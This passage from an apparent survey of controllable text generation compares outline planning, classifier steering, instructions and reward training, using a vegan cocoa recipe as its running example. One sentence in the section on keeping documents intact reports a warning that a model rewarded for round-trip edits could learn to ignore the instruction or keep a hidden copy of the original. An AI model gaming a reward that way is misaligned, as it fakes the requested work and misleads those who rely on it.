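A follow-up study, *Instruct-SCTG* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2023), tested how much the other sentences' targets matter when the writing model reads them directly. It fine-tuned Flan-T5 to write one sentence at a time from a prompt that named the sentence's role. On 200 recipes, 66.0% of steps had the requested stage when the prompt gave only the current stage, 68.3% when it also gave past stages, and 67.5% when it gave all stages. The classifier-steered GPT-2 reached 50.8%.

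The three versions differ much less than Spangher and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the prompt also contains all the text written so far, from which the model can infer most of the past stages. Results for news showed the same pattern, but the classifier that graded them was right only 67% of the time.

### Outlines for stories

A fixed set of labels can't express a target such as "use coconut milk here". Two story-writing systems from 2022 instead take their targets from an outline written in ordinary sentences.

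The earlier system is Re3, which Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Re3*, built to write stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words from a short premise. It works in four stages:

1. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 writes a setting, up to three characters and a three-point outline.
2. GPT-3 drafts four passages for each point. For every passage, the software assembles a new prompt from the relevant character descriptions, a summary of recent events, the current outline point and the end of the previous passage.
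3. Two classifiers rank alternative drafts of each passage, one by how well the draft follows the preceding text and the other by how well it matches the outline point.
4. An editing program records facts about each character and corrects contradictions.

Human judges compared Re3's stories in pairs with stories that GPT-3 had written from the premise and the preceding text. They rated 60.0% of Re3's stories as having a coherent plot, against 45.7% of the GPT-3 stories, and 64.0% as faithful to the premise, against 44.0%. Without the planning stage, coherence was 46.7%, compared with 63.3% for the full system in the same test. Removing the ranking stage had a similar effect.

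The editing program made no significant difference. In a separate test of detecting contradictions about characters, it scored 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A recipe requires similar tracking of its ingredients, and errors there would matter more to the reader.

Re3 often skipped parts of its own three-point outline. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *DOC* with a more detailed outline and stronger enforcement. DOC starts from a similar short outline and has the instruction-tuned GPT-3 divide each point into smaller events, then divide those again. For each new event, it generates several candidates, discards repetitive ones, and chooses among the rest by relevance or by how well they fit the order of events. It also records where each event happens and who is present.

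DOC enforces an item with a FUDGE-style controller, which estimates from the beginning of a passage whether the passage will match the item's description. The researchers trained it on story passages paired with summaries. A controller trained only on matching and mismatched pairs gave high scores to any passage that started on topic, so the text could drift off topic later. They therefore added passages that begin correctly and then switch to text from elsewhere in the story, and labelled the prefixes as wrong from the switch onward.

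DOC starts each outline item with a steering strength of zero. It increases the strength with each further passage until other classifiers classify the item as complete, then resets it to zero. This lets the base model cover the event unaided if it can, and limits the repetition that strong steering causes.

The resulting stories averaged about 3,500 words. Judges compared passages from 20 of them with passages that Re3 generated with the same base model from the same top-level outline. The table also shows the results when the researchers removed one of DOC's two additions. Each row is a separate comparison, so the figures for DOC vary.

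| DOC compared with | Coherent plot | Follows the outline point |
|---|---|---|
| Re3 | 67.6% vs 45.1% | 65.3% vs 37.1% |
| DOC without the detailed outline | 73.5% vs 61.8% | 64.7% vs 41.2% |
| DOC without the controller | 70.6% vs 62.7% | 73.5% vs 52.0% |

The controller clearly made the text follow the outline more closely, but its effect on coherence was not statistically significant. One would expect this from a method that scores each passage against its own target, because a passage can match its outline item and still contradict an earlier passage.

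At the lowest level of the outline, the planned event occurred in 58.5% of cases with the controller and 37.8% without it. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures partly to weak control and partly to the outline, whose items were sometimes vague or out of place. They also report that an occasional error in the outline could cause a series of errors in the story.

### Planning in later systems

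Recent systems often have the same model plan and write the text. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) prompts the model to work out a structure, consider the audience and check its own work in a separate thinking section before writing the answer. Such a plan can cover anything, including how one step affects another, but no separate classifier checks whether the text follows it.

Errors can still start in the plan. *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) argues that when a method works through an outline in sequence, early inconsistencies spread to everything that follows. It adds that a rigid outline makes complex revisions difficult without rewriting much of the earlier text.

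A better outline may not lead to a better text either. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) compared four outline-based methods with three simpler ones. The task is relevant to rewriting because the model had to derive an outline from an existing text and then expand it. The simplest method, a single request with no planning stages, had the worst outline score (2.76; the best was 4.36), but its finished texts ranked second of the seven methods on one overall quality scale and first on another.

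Song reports a moderate rank correlation (0.45 to 0.58) between how faithful the outlines were and how relevant and coherent the texts were. But ranking the seven methods by overall outline score and by overall quality on the first scale gives a correlation of exactly zero. Neither figure is reliable, because each method's quality score is based on nine texts, the same language model wrote and graded them, and Song tested simplified versions of several methods.

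### A plan for the cocoa

Suppose somebody wants to convert the hot cocoa recipe this way. Here is an invented plan with one target per step.

| Original step | Target for the new step |
|---|---|
| Mix cocoa powder, sugar, salt and milk; heat for five or six minutes | Same dry ingredients, with full-fat coconut milk; heat until steaming |
| Add heavy cream and vanilla; heat for three or four minutes without boiling | Add vanilla only; heat for one more minute |
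| Pour into mugs | No change |
| Add toppings | Grated dairy-free chocolate |

Each step is now fairly easy to control. A classifier that checks the opening step for coconut milk would reject water, which a general vegan classifier would accept. It doesn't have to predict whether cream will appear later, because the next target covers that. The plan also keeps the rewrite close to the source, since each target starts from an original step.

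But the difficult decisions are now in the right-hand column, because choosing a target for one sentence can require looking at the others. Leaving out the cream makes sense only because the opening step uses full-fat coconut milk. With oat milk, the next step would need something rich to replace the cream, and more time to heat it.

Let $s$ be the source recipe, $t$ the rewrite with steps $t_1, \dots, t_m$, and $\pi$ a plan with one target $\pi_k$ per step. Then

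$$p(t \mid s, a) = \sum_{\pi} p(\pi \mid s, a)\; p(t \mid \pi, s, a)$$

Sentence-level control simplifies the second factor by treating it as a product of separate steps:

$$p(t \mid \pi, s, a) \approx \prod_{k=1}^{m} p(t_k \mid t_{1:k-1}, \pi_k, s)$$

The first factor is still a distribution over complete plans, in which the choice of milk and the replacement for the cream depend on each other.

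For instance, suppose two good plans are equally common. One uses coconut milk and no cream substitute, and the other uses oat milk and a cream substitute. A planner that chose each target separately, in the right overall proportions, would combine them correctly only half the time. The other half of its plans would have oat milk without a cream substitute or coconut milk with one. Even if the model then followed every target perfectly, half the cocoas would be too thin or too heavy.

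A planner therefore has to choose the second target based on the first, which requires information about what milk and cream contribute to cocoa. Most of the planners described above could not do this. Spangher and colleagues copied their plans from human articles, and the recipe planner predicts only kinds of action. Hegel and colleagues' ingredient prompt comes closer, but its rule-based version replaces each ingredient separately and doesn't cover heating times. The language model that writes DOC's outlines may well have learned about coconut milk, but DOC's filters check for relevance, repetition and the order of events, not for whether a drink has enough fat.

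Moving the decisions into a plan still has practical advantages. The plan is complete before the model writes the recipe, so a judge can check all four targets together instead of scoring an unfinished text. Rejecting a plan also wastes fewer tokens than rejecting a recipe. If a plan takes 40 tokens, ten draft plans take 400, while ten recipes of average length take about 1,660.

A person can also correct the plan. In another test of DOC, people had 15 minutes to edit the plans for 20 stories. When they compared the results with Re3's, they said DOC gave them more control in 80% of cases and Re3 did in 5%. For the cocoa, a cook could read the table in a few seconds and notice that nothing replaced the cream, but the cook would be supplying information missing from the vegan classifier.

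A good plan still needs a controller that can detect small departures from it. DOC's controller was trained on mismatched passages from other parts of the story, which differ from the right passage in many ways. A step that says to heat the coconut milk for five minutes differs from the plan in only one detail, and that training would not teach the controller to penalize it. If the model writes "water" in the opening step despite the plan, the later targets become wrong too.

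## Giving the constraint as an instruction, or training on finished documents

Planning a vegan cocoa takes knowledge of cooking and a view of the whole recipe, and a vegan classifier has neither. An instruction-tuned model, a language model trained to follow requests in ordinary language, may have both, because it learned about cooking from its training text and receives the recipe in its prompt. Another approach is to train the model on scores for finished documents. Both approaches can sample tokens from the model's own probabilities, without a classifier scoring unfinished text.

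### The source and the constraint in one prompt

Developers train an instruction-tuned model on examples that combine a request, any text the request refers to, and a good answer. The loss is the same as for paired recipes, with the request $u$ in place of the control code.

A control code has to exist before training, but a user can write an instruction that no training example contained. Instruction training examples also cover many kinds of task, so a model can learn from translations, summaries and corrections that its answer should depend on the source, which it can't learn from a collection of tagged recipes.

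A user might ask the model to make the cocoa recipe vegan, keep it as rich as the original and adjust the heating times. When the model chooses a liquid for the first step, its input includes the heavy cream in the original's second step. The model can also act on the instructions about richness and timing, which the vegan classifier could not represent.

None of this forces the model to comply. An instruction changes the next-token probabilities only as far as training taught the model to change them, and "milk" may keep some of its probability. How well instructions work has to be measured in experiments.

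### Instructions against steering in 2024

*Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) compared plain instructions with four steering methods, including FUDGE, DExperts and NeuroLogic. NeuroLogic avoids scoring unfinished text by having the model write out the most likely continuation after each candidate token, then scoring the result. Most of the tests used an instruction-tuned version of the seven-billion-parameter Mistral model.

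Ashok and Póczos trained their classifiers on better data than many earlier studies used. The model they wanted to control wrote the training texts and a capable language model labelled them, so the classifiers learned from the kind of text they would later score.

For each method, three paid annotators rated 50 texts (20 for the topic task) from 1 to 10. The table gives average ratings for how well the texts met the constraint. "Reranking" means generating several candidates and keeping the one the classifier scores highest. The study's first author wrote all the human texts.

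| Task | Human | Instruction | Instruction with two examples | FUDGE | NeuroLogic | Reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 7.92 | 7.86 | 7.72 | 7.35 | 7.48 | 6.56 |
| Positive | 8.04 | 8.11 | 7.69 | 7.49 | 7.53 | 7.67 |
| World news | 7.84 | 7.89 | 7.72 | 7.14 | 7.21 | 7.16 |
| Sensationalist | 7.24 | 7.20 | 7.04 | 7.18 | 6.93 | 6.75 |
| Exciting | 7.44 | 7.53 | 7.55 | 6.97 | 7.03 | 6.75 |
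| Ironic story | 7.91 | 7.65 | 7.18 | – | – | 7.12 |

A plain instruction beat both steering methods on every task in the table, although Ashok and Póczos made no effort to find good wording. On the sensationalist task, FUDGE was only 0.02 points behind the instruction and beat the instruction with examples. But scores on that task differ little between methods, and even text written with no control scored 7.08. FUDGE and NeuroLogic have no scores for irony because they took too long to run.

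However, instructions worked less well than NeuroLogic on some formal rules. When the output had to contain exactly two sentences, NeuroLogic succeeded every time and the instructed model 92% of the time. For exactly three sentences, the rates were 96% and 88%. For exactly one sentence, the instructed model did better, succeeding 88% of the time compared with 50% for NeuroLogic. Neither could reliably count words. When the output had to contain exactly five, the instructed model complied 12% of the time and NeuroLogic 3%. No method produced a text with exactly one noun.

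Prompting also did worse on a more ordinary property in Lorandi and Belz's comparison, where an instructed Llama 2 fell well short of GeDi on topic. Both studies used models from 2023, so they provide little evidence about current ones. They also provide little evidence about controlling substance. Apart from the ironic stories, the texts in Ashok and Póczos's study were continuations of a short opening, and no method had to preserve a source document. The study did not test combining an instruction with steering, which somebody with both tools would probably try first.

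### Training on finished documents

An instruction-tuned model learns from examples of good answers, and somebody has to supply them. If a scorer can judge finished rewrites, developers can instead let the model write its own and adjust it towards those that score well. Write $p$ for the base model, $\pi$ for the model in training and $r(s,t)$ for the score of rewrite $t$ of source $s$. A common objective is

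$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \pi}\big[r(s,t)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, p\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. It is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the drift is penalized.

The best possible $\pi$ has a simple form. Define a distribution that multiplies each document's base probability by the exponential of its scaled reward:

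$$\pi^*(t \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\; p(t \mid s)\; e^{\,r(s,t)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(s) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the optimum is $\pi = \pi^*$. Mudgal and colleagues aim for the same trade-off between reward and drift, but they make the adjustment while the model generates text.

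Suppose the reward is 1 for a vegan recipe and 0 otherwise, and 2% of the base model's rewrites are vegan. With $\beta = 0.25$, the odds of a vegan recipe rise by a factor of $e^4 \approx 55$, and about 53% of rewrites become vegan. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000 and the share is 99.8%. In both cases, the vegan recipes keep the same probabilities relative to one another, as they would under exact conditioning.

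The model still has to write token by token, and for that it needs a forecast. Summing $\pi^*$ over all endings $z$ of the document gives its next-token probabilities, where $x$ is the prefix and $y$ a candidate token:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x, s) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x, s)\;\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\Big[e^{\,r(s,\,xyz)/\beta}\Big]$$

The last factor is a prediction about the finished document, much like the value function. Training makes the model's parameters approximate the whole product, so generation doesn't require a separate prefix classifier. Scoring is also easier, because the scorer reads only complete recipes and can compare each with its source.

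The network may learn the forecast imperfectly, and it has few successes to learn from if good documents are rare. If one rewrite in 10,000 passes, a training run that samples 10,000 rewrites produces about one success. Rejection sampling has the same success rate, but it has to generate and discard drafts for every new document, whereas training does most of its computation once.

Errors in the scorer carry over to the trained model. If the scorer overrates some kind of recipe by $\delta$, training raises the probability of those recipes by an extra factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a scorer that gives an extra 0.2 to any recipe mentioning tofu makes such recipes about 7.4 times as likely as they should be. If the scorer checks only for animal products, training doesn't change the base model's relative odds of water and coconut milk.

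An early version of this idea for controlled generation came from Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. They start from a requirement on the model's output as a whole, such as that all texts concern sport and half of them mention a female character. Among all distributions that meet the requirement, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. If $\phi_i(t)$ measures feature $i$ of text $t$, the solution again multiplies base probabilities by an exponential:

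$$\pi^*(t) \;\propto\; p(t)\; \exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\, \phi_i(t)\Big)$$

The user specifies the share of texts that should have each feature, and the software finds the weights $\lambda_i$. For example, raising a feature from 2% of texts to 50% requires $\lambda = \log 49 \approx 3.9$. When every text must have the feature, the solution is the base model's distribution restricted to texts that have it. Classifier steering is meant to approximate this exact conditioning.

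Khalifa and colleagues then train a copy of GPT-2 towards this target as follows:

1. Draw complete texts from a sampling model, which at first is the base model.
2. Weight each text by its target probability divided by its probability under the sampling model.
3. Adjust the new model to make the heavily weighted texts more likely.
4. Whenever the new model comes closer to the target than the sampling model is, use it as the sampling model from then on.

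The last step matters when the target property is rare. A text that breaks a strict constraint has weight zero, so it contributes nothing to training, and a sampling model that has already moved towards the target produces fewer such texts.

They developed the method partly because simpler reward training had often gone wrong. They cite earlier findings that it could raise the average reward while making the text less coherent and fluent, and work from 2017 and 2019 that added a KL penalty to prevent this. The penalty keeps the model close to fluent text, but it gives the model no information about qualities the scorer doesn't measure.

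### Keeping the rest of the document intact

Nobody seems to have repeated Hegel and colleagues' vegan experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. But several recent studies measure parts of the task, including whether a model can make an edit without damaging the rest of the document.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including recipes. They asked each model to make an edit and then undo it. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original, so no human has to write a reference answer. Most documents were 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the prompt also contained 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of other files on the same topic that the edits didn't require.

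Each field has its own similarity measure. For recipes, it compares the ingredients (40% of the score), the steps (40%) and the tips (20%). Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot.

The table shows how much of the original remained on average. A large error is a drop of at least ten points in one edit and its reversal.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large error in the first 2 edits |
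|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 77.2% |

A few large errors caused about 80% or more of the total loss, while many other edits were nearly perfect. The weaker models mostly deleted material. The strongest mostly kept it but made it wrong, which is harder to notice because the document still looks complete.

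Results were worse for longer documents. With documents of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 kept 97.3% after two edits and 91.4% after twenty. With 10,000 tokens, it kept 90.1% after two edits and 59.9% after twenty. Models also did worse on ordinary prose, including recipes and fiction, than on computer code, and worse on edits that reorganized a whole document than on local ones.

Converting one cocoa recipe is a single edit of a short text, so the 97.3% is a better guide than the figures for twenty edits. But the test measures how closely a text matches its source after a change is made and reversed, not whether a model keeps to a lasting constraint, so it doesn't show whether a model would make the recipe vegan. The scores are also improving quickly. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 came out sixteen months apart, so the table may well understate what the newest models can do.

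Laban and colleagues suggest that developers could use the same round trips to train models, but warn that a model rewarded only for recovering the original could learn to ignore the first instruction and leave the document unchanged, or to keep a copy of the original in its answer. A reward for rewriting would have to cover both making the requested change and preserving everything else.

Even asking a model to change a text's style can alter its substance. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) gives the example of a model asked to paraphrase a sentence in which researchers "show" that a single meal had a lasting effect. The model wrote that their analysis "proves" it.

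### Changing everything that depends on an edit

The opposite mistake is to change too little. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on edits that affect other parts of a document, such as rewriting a figure caption that later paragraphs rely on. When the models received the whole document with the request, their edits passed all the checks in 41% of cases on average, and the best model reached 45%.

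Their own system first maps which parts of the document depend on which. To find unstated dependencies, it uses a language model to check whether removing one passage would leave another incomplete or ambiguous. For each edit, it gives the model the target passage, the passages it relies on and those that rely on it. Afterwards it checks references, terms and related passages for inconsistencies. This raised the average pass rate to 78%.

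In the cocoa recipe, such a map should link the heating time to the milk. But the comparison is biased in the map's favor, because the models that received the whole document could change only the targeted section. Even if they detected that a later paragraph needed correcting, they could not correct it. Wang and colleagues also describe 1,900 test cases, but the numbers they list for the six types of edit add up to 880. Most of the edits concerned references, structure and wording, which are easier to trace than the effect of coconut milk on a heating time.

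Retelling a story in a new setting is a closer match in substance. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) asked models to move 207 classic short stories, all under 1,200 words, to modern times while keeping the themes, central conflict and characters. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for plot holes, which they define as statements that contradict what the rest of the story implies.

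The detector flagged 14% of the original stories. Among the retellings, it flagged 27% of those by Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best result, and 53% of those by GPT-4o-mini, the worst. In a typical flaw, the model changed the setting without changing the details that depended on it. For example, nobody in a fairy tale needs to be surprised when a horse talks to its owner, but the story stops making sense if the same scene moves to a modern city and still nobody reacts.

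Summaries had a related problem. The detector flagged 31% of a set of original fairy tales and 45% of GPT-4o's summaries, the lowest rate of any model on this task. In one story, a dragon is asleep for a year, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon is still asleep when he chases the prince.

The detector itself makes mistakes. On a test set with equal numbers of intact stories and stories with a planted flaw, its accuracy was 74%, slightly below the 76% of English students. If the original stories contain no real plot holes, the 14% it flagged are all false alarms, and an accuracy of 74% then means that it finds about 62% of the planted flaws. The true share of flawed retellings would be

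$$\frac{\text{share flagged} - 0.14}{0.62 - 0.14}$$

This gives 27% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-4o-mini. Both figures depend on the detector working equally well on retellings, which is doubtful. Language models sometimes flagged the ordinary magic of fairy tales as an error, and they might do so more often when the setting is modern. The models are also from 2024, and models two years newer may give different results.

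In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at finding planted flaws fell to 56% on stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, where guessing gets 50%. The best model, o1, reached only 61%, and allowing more reasoning usually didn't help. A scorer this weak would be a poor basis for training a model to write consistent long documents, because the reward would hardly distinguish sound ones from flawed ones.

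### Contradictions over thousands of words

Results look much better for stories that models write from scratch. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts, each asking for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and counted contradictions, such as a character whose name changes. The table gives the averages for some of the models.

| Model | Words per story | Contradictions found per 10,000 words |
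|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 |

At 0.09 contradictions per story, GPT-5 would produce about one contradiction every eleven stories. Contradictions grew roughly in proportion to story length, and the most common types concerned factual details and the order of events. Keeping these consistent is similar to tracking which milk is in the pot.

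The language model o4-mini counted the contradictions. It first collected suspicious passages of each type, then compared them in pairs and quoted its evidence, which should work better than asking it to judge a whole story. But models of the same period were poor at detecting flaws planted in long stories, so o4-mini may have missed many contradictions. The counts are therefore safer for comparing models than as absolute rates.

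The task also avoids the difficulty of rewriting a document such as a recipe, where the model has to change some facts and keep the rest. A model inventing a story can choose facts that fit together. In the study, stories written from only a minimal plot idea had more contradictions than those built on a longer outline or an existing opening, but none of the prompts required the model to change a fact that other parts of an existing text depended on.

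*ConWriter* (2026) repeated the test on 20 stories of at least 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words, using smaller or cheaper models such as GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Adding its consistency-control system around the model lowered the density of errors for all three model families compared with a direct request. A plain instruction therefore still leaves some avoidable contradictions, at least with models of this class.

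Many of the rules in long-text benchmarks have nothing to do with substance, so the scores need some care in interpretation. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), for instance, requires chosen sections of a text to begin with a given letter, contain a given keyword, and follow a given theme. Only the theme governs content, and a model can satisfy it one section at a time, whereas a vegan rewrite can't be done that way.

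### Recipes and other instructions for people

The closest study to a vegan rewrite by instruction is *Tailoring with Targeted Precision* (Lal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It used more than 200 how-to guides from WikiHow, each with a special requirement, such as planting a garden without pesticides. The best system used one language model to edit the guide and then another to check whether a person could still carry it out. It beat a single prompted model by 10.5 percentage points. A separate check for coherence may be worth adding even when a model can read the source and the request together.

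A substitution can look sensible and still break the constraint. *Large language models in clinical nutrition*, a review, describes a study in which ChatGPT wrote diets for people with food allergies. It usually left out the right foods, but it put almond milk in a nut-free diet. Almond milk is a common replacement for dairy, so the model may have followed a familiar pattern without checking it against the constraint.

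Models can also leave out ingredients that people consider essential to a dish. *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (2026) compared human and machine versions of dishes adapted to other countries' cuisines. It found that the models omitted many such ingredients, though the ones they used mostly appeared in the human versions too. Cocoa with nothing rich in it would be a mild case of the same problem. However, the study covered cuisines rather than diets, and a diet at least has clear rules about what to remove.

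*Adaptafood* adapts recipes to diets without giving a model instructions. It looks for substitute ingredients whose numerical representations resemble the original's, and it can restrict the candidates to vegan or vegetarian foods. This makes the dietary restriction easy to enforce, but swapping an ingredient doesn't rewrite the recipe steps that use it.

### What classifiers and codes can still add

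Steering has a strength setting that a user can increase gradually until a text is formal enough. An instruction has no such setting, so a request for "slightly more formal" English leaves the amount to the model. The setting is useful for tone but less so for a diet, because a recipe that still contains some animal products isn't vegan. For a quantity such as sugar, a user can state the number of grams in the instruction.

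Users of a classifier or a control code also don't have to find the right wording. In Ashok and Póczos's study, adding two examples to the instruction lowered Mistral's score for positive sentiment from 8.11 to 7.69 but raised that of another model, MPT, from 7.73 to 8.02. These shifts are about as large as some of the gaps between instructions and steering, and a user could hardly predict their direction. A control code has only one form, and a classifier's score doesn't depend on the wording of the request. Both depend on which texts somebody labelled, which is harder for a user to change than a sentence in a prompt.

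Steering remains most clearly useful for models that follow instructions badly or not at all. FUDGE raised the toxicity-avoidance rating of Mistral without instruction tuning from 6.48 to 7.38, and MPT gained about a point. Small instruction-following models can fail badly at substitution. In an example from *Fine-tuning Language Models for Recipe Generation* (2025), Phi-2 replaced the allergens in a cottage cheese waffle recipe and produced a list of dozens of ingredients, including vegan margarine, ricotta, soy sauce, capers and dill. Steering could remove the ricotta for a dairy-free diet, but fixing a waffle recipe that contains soy sauce and capers would require a better base model.

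A classifier can still serve as a safeguard for a model that follows instructions well. The instructed model supplies the base probabilities $p(t \mid s, u)$, and the software blocks listed animal products during writing or checks each finished recipe. Suppose the model writes a vegan version in 1 of 50 tries without the instruction and in 19 of 20 with it. If a final check rejects failures, getting a vegan recipe takes 50 drafts on average without the instruction and about 1.05 with it. Any requirement about richness still has to be included in the request or tested by a separate check.
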